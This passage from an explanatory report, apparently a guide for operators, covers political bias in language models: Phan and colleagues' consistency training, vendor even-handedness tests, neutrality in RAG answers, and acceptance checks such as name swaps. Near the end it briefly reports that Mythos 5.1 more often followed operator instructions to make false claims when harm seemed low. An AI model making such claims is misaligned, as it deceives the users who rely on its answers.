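| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

After retraining on about 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, overtook every commercial model in the study on both averages. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date, but Qwen3-14B's improvement was large.

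A model with a Sentiment Consistency of 61.5% is still considerably biased. If the three judgements count as 100%, 50% and 0%, then between 39% and 77% of the pairs showed some difference in treatment, depending on how many of those differences were slight.

Some of the improvement may come from training on similar questions, since "Tell me how good X is" appears in both the training prompts and the test. But the trained model did about as well on most of the other templates, with Sentiment Consistency between 52% and 67%. Grok 4.1 Fast beat it on two templates, scoring 70% and 71%, but scored only 18% on the plainest one. An operator can't control how users phrase their questions, so the trained model is probably the safer choice because its scores vary less.

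Anthropic's 2025 even-handedness test, which uses quite different prompts, provides better evidence. It checks whether a model helps with or declines matching requests from both sides. After training, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 82% to 98%, while the best commercial model compared scored 91%. Refusals fell from 4% to zero. The trained model also mentioned opposing views slightly more often, in 43% of answers instead of 39%, so it did not become helpful simply by dropping them.

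The training also shifted the model's own policy preferences. Phan and colleagues had the model choose between US policy proposals and placed its choices on an axis with Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. After training, its position moved from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the middle but still clearly on the Democratic side. A model can therefore treat the two sides more equally without its own preferences becoming centrist.

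### Who decides where the middle is

The training defines "balanced" as the midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing answer, both written by Gemini. If the left-wing answer is more extreme than the right-wing one, the midpoint leans left. On a hypothetical scale where 0 is neutral, answers at −4 and +2 have a midpoint of −1, so the training would reward the model for a slight left-wing slant.

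Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the model would inherit any such asymmetry. They checked the anchors with another language model, which judged 94% of Gemini's pairs to be strongly distinguishable and found that almost none leaned the wrong way. The check was useful, since only 12% of GPT-5.5's pairs met the same standard. It showed that the two anchors pointed in opposite directions, but not that they were equally far from the centre. The researchers suggest that people could write and label the anchors instead, but they have not tried this.

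A midpoint may also be the wrong target when one side has better evidence. The researchers reply that the training targets only the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing framings and keeps positions that have consensus. The instructions for both anchors also forbid false claims, which offers some protection. For policy preferences, the researchers suggest that a developer might imitate the recommendations of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate on an issue, instead of aiming for the midpoint.

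The choice of pairs involves similar judgements. Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, is paired with Nick Fuentes, a far-right one, and the score falls if the model writes about Fuentes more harshly. Whether that is bias depends on what the two men have said. Equal averages for two parties raise the same problem when only one is in a scandal, so a perfect score isn't necessarily the right goal.

Language models also did all the scoring. The team used different models for training and testing, so the trained model couldn't succeed just by learning GPT-5.5's scoring patterns. They also repeated the test with three other judges. Sentiment Consistency after training ranged from 45.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro to 61.5% with GPT-5.5, so the headline figure is the highest of the four. The trained model still had the highest average with every judge, although this check left out Grok 4.1 Fast, its closest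 competitor. The judges' agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all four share.

The topics come from American and Western politics. Phan and colleagues say the method would work similarly in other countries and multi-party systems if a developer chose suitable topics. They haven't tested this, and it may be harder than they suggest, because it isn't clear which two anchors would define balance among many parties.

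The training and the tests also use single questions. In a longer conversation, a user may reveal a political opinion while asking about something else, and the model may then become more or less helpful. The researchers acknowledge that detecting this would require more advanced tests.

The most important gap for a media-monitoring company is that none of the reported tests measures whether a model's sentiment label changes when politicians' names are swapped in a sentence. These labels can remain biased even when the model's essays are fair.

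One of the study's other results gives a hint of what might happen. The researchers asked the model to choose between outcomes that affected different people, and estimated from its choices how many lives of one kind it would trade for another. A ratio of 1 means equal value. I convert their logarithmic averages into ordinary ratios here:

| Category | Typical ratio before training | Typical ratio after training |
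|---|---|---|
| Race | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientation | 28 | 4.8 |
| Religion | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Public figures | 35 | 15 |

After retraining, the model valued conservatives, socialists and other political groups much more equally, but the gap for named public figures remained large. According to the researchers, a few highly polarising people still received low values. The list of 64 figures includes entertainers and scientists as well as politicians, and valuing lives differs greatly from labelling sentences. Even so, training on political topics seems to have had less effect on the model's associations with particular people, the associations that matter in a name-swap test.

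### Whether an instruction would do as well

Retraining takes more work than writing a prompt, so Phan and colleagues also tested the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations on its Claude website. They compared Claude Opus 4.7 with and without these instructions:

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instructions | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
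| With the instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The instructions made the tone more even but made the answers less helpful by almost the same amount. The researchers conclude that prompting alone doesn't remove this kind of bias, and that a test with only one of the two scores would have been misleading.

Part of the loss probably comes from how the test defines helpfulness. Anthropic instructs Claude to make the best case for a position when a user asks for it, and then to end with opposing perspectives. The judge is told to allow a brief caveat but to lower the score when opposing arguments take up much of the answer. Claude may therefore have lost points for doing what Anthropic asked. A student writing a debate speech might find the opposing perspectives annoying, while someone trying to understand an issue might want them.

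The experiment also doesn't directly compare prompting with retraining, because Claude was given the prompt and Qwen3-14B was retrained. Giving Qwen3-14B the same instructions would have shown how much of its improvement a prompt could achieve.

### Training can also add a slant

The same techniques can make a model more biased. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models, ten times each, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. Rozado then shifted models' stated politics to the left, to the right or towards the centre by fine-tuning them on modest amounts of political text, though questionnaires are a limited measure of bias.

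Political Consistency Training would be easy to misuse. It gives the highest reward to answers at the midpoint between the anchors. A developer who moved that reward to one anchor would train the model to slant its answers while appearing objective. Users would have trouble noticing the slant, since the anchors avoid false claims and open advocacy. An outside tester would have a better chance of detecting it with paired prompts.

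A slant can also appear unintentionally, as the widening gaps in the race and gender experiment showed. Phan and colleagues cite a study by Potter and colleagues in which 18 models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and the preference grew stronger after fine-tuning. A developer who retrains a model for an unrelated purpose, such as friendlier answers, could therefore change how it treats politicians.

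### How far the training carries over

Retraining has its main advantage over name replacement only if it also changes the model's behaviour in cases that the training didn't include, and there is reason to doubt that it does. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is discussing character in general, not political bias, but Anthropic has a great deal of experience with such training.

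Phan and colleagues' results are more encouraging in some respects, because their training carried over to new prompts, to a different test of even-handedness and to choices about people's lives. It carried over least to named public figures. A developer who wants equal sentiment labels for politicians would probably do better to include name-swapped sentences in the training than to rely on balanced essays alone.

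Later training can also undo an improvement. GPT-5 averaged 64.7% on the two consistency scores, but GPT-5.2 averaged 43.0%, mostly because GPT-5.2 was less helpful. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the changes that caused the drop.

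## Testing a corrected system and weighing what the correction costs

A correction that works in an experiment can fail in a deployed system, where the prompt, the articles or the model may differ. Operators can detect this with an acceptance test, a fixed set of checks the system must pass before anyone relies on its output.

### The acceptance test

The operator should set limits before seeing any results, because without them almost any result can look acceptable once the system is ready to launch. If a media-monitoring company grades 10,000 sentences about each party leader and could defend at most 100 extra negative labels to a client, its limit is one percentage point.

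| Check | What the tester does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Name swaps | Puts many politicians' names into the same articles | Labels change with the name, or one party's politicians score lower on average |
| Party attribution | Gives one fictional politician a different party in each version | Clear praise becomes "neutral" when the politician belongs to a particular party |
| Paired prompts | Makes the same request about each side | One side gets a detailed essay and the other a short list |
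| Errors by party | Compares the system's labels with human ones | The system finds 90% of the positive sentences about one party and 70% of those about another |
| Refusals | Counts declined requests for each side | The model jokes about one party's leader but not the other's |
| Factual accuracy | Checks answers against the sources and counts the facts in them | Answers are balanced but leave out a decisive vote, or contain false claims |
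| Languages | Repeats the checks in every language in use | The system passes in English and fails in Arabic |
| Repeats | Runs everything again after a change of model, prompt or politicians | A system that passed in spring fails after an update |

The name-swap test should cover the whole system, including the software that replaces names. If that software misses a surname, the label may change with the name, which would raise inconsistency above zero. But name swaps can't reveal identity leaks. Those can show up only when errors are compared by party, if the system does worse on real articles about one side.

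For party attribution, the tester should first separate clear sentences from vague ones, for instance by asking human coders to label them without seeing the party. If the coders agree on a sentence, its label shouldn't depend on the party.

Checking errors by party takes the most work because it needs many human labels. Suppose the system mislabels 20% of the sentences about one party and 15% of those about another. With 500 labelled sentences per party, this 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.7 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,800 sentences per party. A company that can't afford that many labels should at least report the margin.

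Refusals also need a separate count for each side. An overall rate of 5% could mean that the model declines 5% of requests from each side, or 10% from one and none from the other.

A system that passes in one language may fail in another. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, such as the Greek-Turkish dispute over the Aegean islands. They reworded the questions, added arguments for one or both sides, and translated them into local languages. Stances stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Changing the language influenced stances more than any other method, and models tended to support the country whose language the question was in. Some of the changes were probably random, because the researchers used a high temperature of 0.9. Many questions also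 offered only two sides, which can make a model look more opinionated than it would be in conversation. A company that monitors Greek and Turkish news should still test its system in both languages.

The test also needs repeating, because a newer model isn't necessarily fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 67.5% on Phan and colleagues' two consistency scores, but the newer Grok 4.3 averaged only 48.4%. After an election, the tester should add the new office-holders and check that none of the fictional names now belongs to a real politician. Contractors covered by the GSA's clause need a test they can run within its seven-day reporting deadline.

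### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their assistants

AI developers publish results for some of these checks. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One question on immigration is why the US is funding "racist border militarization", and another is why it doesn't use the military against an invasion.

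GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the responses for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without a good reason

The bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst-case scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones.

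OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of political responses could show signs of bias.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines bias and instead measures certain behaviours. The five faults do amount to a working definition, but it is narrow. Several of them concern how the model reacts to the user's opinions, and a model could avoid those faults and still describe two party leaders differently. OpenAI also used one of the models it was testing as the grader.

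Anthropic published its own test, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a month later, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against what it calls "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposing political perspectives, for instance asking for a persuasive essay on healthcare policy from each party's side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both answers were equally thorough and well supported, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

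| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic ran the Claude models with the standing instructions from its website, including one to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the results, so part of GPT-5's deficit may come from the set-up, although Gemini came first without them either.

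The choice of grader also matters, though it seems to matter less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The models' higher agreement doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, since they may make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score, the lowest in the table, therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts such a pair as equal treatment.

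Anthropic used the test again in its *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Without standing instructions, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from more equal treatment of requests for humorous political stories and for arguments to persuade the user. Scores for older models change when Anthropic updates the evaluation, so models are best compared within one system card.

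The same card includes an election test with 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. Mythos 5.1 declined nearly all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. In longer adversarial conversations, it responded appropriately 90% of the time, give or take 5 points. These results are a useful check on refusals, but they measure how the model handles misuse more than whether it is biased.

A score of 98.3% on Anthropic's even-handedness test leaves little room to distinguish between good models. A stricter test can give the same model a much lower score. Before Phan and colleagues retrained it, Qwen3-14B scored 82% on Anthropic's test but only 20.9% for Sentiment Consistency. A vendor's claim that its model is "95% even-handed" therefore means little unless the buyer knows which test the vendor used.

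People can also grade the answers. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford's business school and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral made users trust them more. An operator could have people from several parties grade a sample of paired answers and compare their grades with the automated ones, though perceived slant isn't proof of bias.

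Both companies' tests focus on US politics, and neither swaps politicians' names in a text the model has to classify. So a media-monitoring company that buys a model with excellent published scores still has to run its own name swaps.

### When balance costs content

A system can seem less biased only because its answers contain less information. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question.

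The researchers collected 1,907 questions about US news and paired each with three articles, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. GPT-4o-mini answered every question from each article separately, and the researchers split its answers into about 71,400 individual facts. They counted a fact as biased if it came from only one of the three articles and its inclusion could sway readers. About 5,200 facts met this definition, though they could still be true. In one example about a special election in North Carolina, the NBC News article emphasised the scandal surrounding the race, and the Fox News article emphasised a rally by Donald Trump.

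Other models then answered the questions from all three articles together. The researchers scored each answer on two main measures:

coverage = neutral facts the answer includes / all neutral facts from the three separate answers

bias ratio = biased facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

Two of the four corrections tested were prompts. One explained how left, centre and right outlets report and instructed the model to balance them, and the other was a short statement asking for neutrality. The remaining two corrections trained the model on pairs of answers graded for bias, one using DPO and the other using reinforcement learning with a reward model.

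| Correction | Llama 2 7B, coverage | Llama 2 7B, bias ratio | Qwen2 7B, coverage | Qwen2 7B, bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 7.9% | 54.0% | 10.0% |
| Explanation of outlets' reporting | 43.7% | 7.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Neutrality statement | 43.7% | 6.7% | 42.8% | 6.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 40.4% | 6.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DPO | 22.8% | 2.6% | 20.6% | 2.4% |

DPO reduced the bias ratio most, but it also removed about half of the neutral facts from Llama's answers and more than 60% from Qwen's. The prompts lowered Llama's coverage by only one point, which is within the margin of error, but they lowered Qwen's by between 9 and 11 points.

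Lai and colleagues conclude that the corrections worked mainly by shortening the answers. As evidence, they measured the share of each side's biased facts that still appeared in the answer. After DPO, this share rose slightly for all three kinds of outlet in both models.

That result is hard to reconcile with the bias ratio. If an answer repeats the same share of the biased facts but contains fewer facts overall, biased facts should make up a larger share of it, but the ratio fell by two-thirds or more. The averages may cover different sets of answers. The answers clearly lost content, but it is uncertain whether the training also filtered out some biased facts.

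Another result casts doubt on the neutrality statement. When the researchers added one extra passage from the web to Llama's sources, with no request for neutrality, its bias ratio fell to 6.6% and its coverage stayed about the same. With the neutrality statement, the ratio was 6.7%, so the statement worked no better than the extra passage.

Newer and larger models weren't consistently less biased. Qwen3 8B had the same bias ratio as Qwen2 7B, and Llama 3.1 8B had a higher one than Llama 2 7B. The largest model tested had 72 billion weights, so the most capable current models might behave differently. Human annotators also agreed only moderately on which facts were biased.

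An operator should therefore report coverage beside every bias score. For summaries, a person can measure coverage by listing the facts a reader needs from each source and counting how many remain in the corrected version. Developers can build the same safeguard into training, as Political Consistency Training does by giving no reward to a balanced answer that lacks substance.

### When balance conflicts with truth

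Accurate statements sometimes favour one side, so a correction aimed at equal treatment could make a model less truthful. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found an early sign of this conflict in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They collected science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw false answers from models, and obvious facts generated by language models. They removed the small amount of political content they found in this data, then used the rest to train reward models to score true statements above false ones.

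The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of four datasets and three model sizes. The lean usually grew with model size. It was strong on labour unions and reversed on the death penalty.

This doesn't show that left-wing opinions are truer, because statements about the death penalty or unions often express values, which training on scientific facts can't settle. To test whether superficial wording caused the left-wing lean, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that used only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on the generated facts but not on the other three datasets, so wording probably explains only part of the result. They also warn that the reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of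 truth.

The lean may also come from the political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both sides of every pair and may have made the left-leaning statements sound more like the true ones in the training data. The reward models were small, with at most 6.9 billion weights, and are now out of date.

More recent results suggest that balance and accuracy can improve together. In the 2026 experiment by Panchagnula and colleagues, summaries with a requested slant were much less accurate than ordinary ones, so removing that kind of slant shouldn't make summaries less accurate. Mythos 5.1 was also more even-handed than Mythos 5 with no clear loss of factual accuracy, since its small drop on factual questions was within the margin of error. But many other things changed between those two models, so the comparison can't show how even-handedness training affects accuracy.

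False balance is still a risk. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 more often followed operators' instructions to make false claims when the harm seemed low. An operator who tells such a model to present two credible sides of every question may get two even when the evidence supports only one.

To check whether a correction has made the system more balanced by making it less truthful, a tester can prepare two sets of factual questions, one with answers that are awkward for the left and one with answers that are awkward for the right. Accuracy on both sets should stay the same after the correction.

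### When one measure improves and another doesn't

Cabello and colleagues found no correlation between biased associations and unequal performance in 13 small models, so an operator can't use one to estimate the other. They measured associations by how strongly each model linked "he" and "she" with different occupations. To measure performance, they had the models fill in missing words and compared how often the guesses matched women's and men's answers.

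RoBERTa-base was among the most biased models on one measure of association, but it had the smallest gap between women and men on one of the two performance measures. Which models were the most biased also depended on which of the three measures of association was used.

With only thirteen models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate relationship. It also tested gender rather than politics, where the relationship might be stronger. The result is a good reason to measure both things, but it doesn't prove that they are unrelated.

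The same problem can be expected in politics because, according to research cited by Cabello and colleagues, Democrats on Twitter mentioned Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans did. If a developer weakened a model's negative associations with Trump's name, the change would mostly affect how the model classifies Democrats' posts. A media-monitoring report might then label Trump more fairly, while a moderation tool might still make just as many mistakes on Republicans' posts.

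When two checks disagree, the operator should give priority to the one that measures the harm more directly. In moderation, that is usually the comparison of errors by party, because a wrong decision removes someone's post or leaves abuse online. In sentiment classification, it is the name-swap test, along with enough human labels to confirm that the system still classifies the sentences correctly. The four fairness standards can't all hold at once, so a test report should state which one the operator chose.

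### Which correction suits which use

The choice of correction depends mainly on whether the task needs the real name and whether the operator can change the model. The expected gains below come from different experiments with different measures, so they show what is plausible for each use but can't be used to rank the corrections.

| Use | Feasible corrections | Expected gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
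| News classification | Fictional names, with scores averaged over several names if the budget allows | About half of the inconsistency, according to CEA-List; probably less in articles with identity leaks | Misread sarcasm, and an extra request for each additional name |
| Research labelling | Hidden names and party labels, or a small classifier trained on masked or random names | Better recognition of obscure people: Dayanik and Padó's classifier found 80.3% of their claims instead of 74.5% | Human labels for training and checking, and less accurate labels for a writer's own political position |
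| Moderation | A classifier trained on random names, with a limit on errors for each group | Unknown for politicians | Labelled posts from every group, and missed abuse when an insult depends on who the target is |
| Summaries | Self-correction, or fictional names that the software changes back afterwards | With self-correction, neutrality rose from 2.47 to 4.49 out of 5 in Panchagnula and colleagues' test; probably less for a slant nobody requested | Three texts to generate instead of one, and possibly missing facts |
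| Chat assistants | Instructions from the operator, or Political Consistency Training by the developer | In tests by Phan and colleagues, Sentiment Consistency rose by 11.5 points with instructions and by 40.6 points with training, on different models | With instructions, 11.9 points of Helpfulness Consistency; with training, access to the weights and a disputed choice of midpoint |
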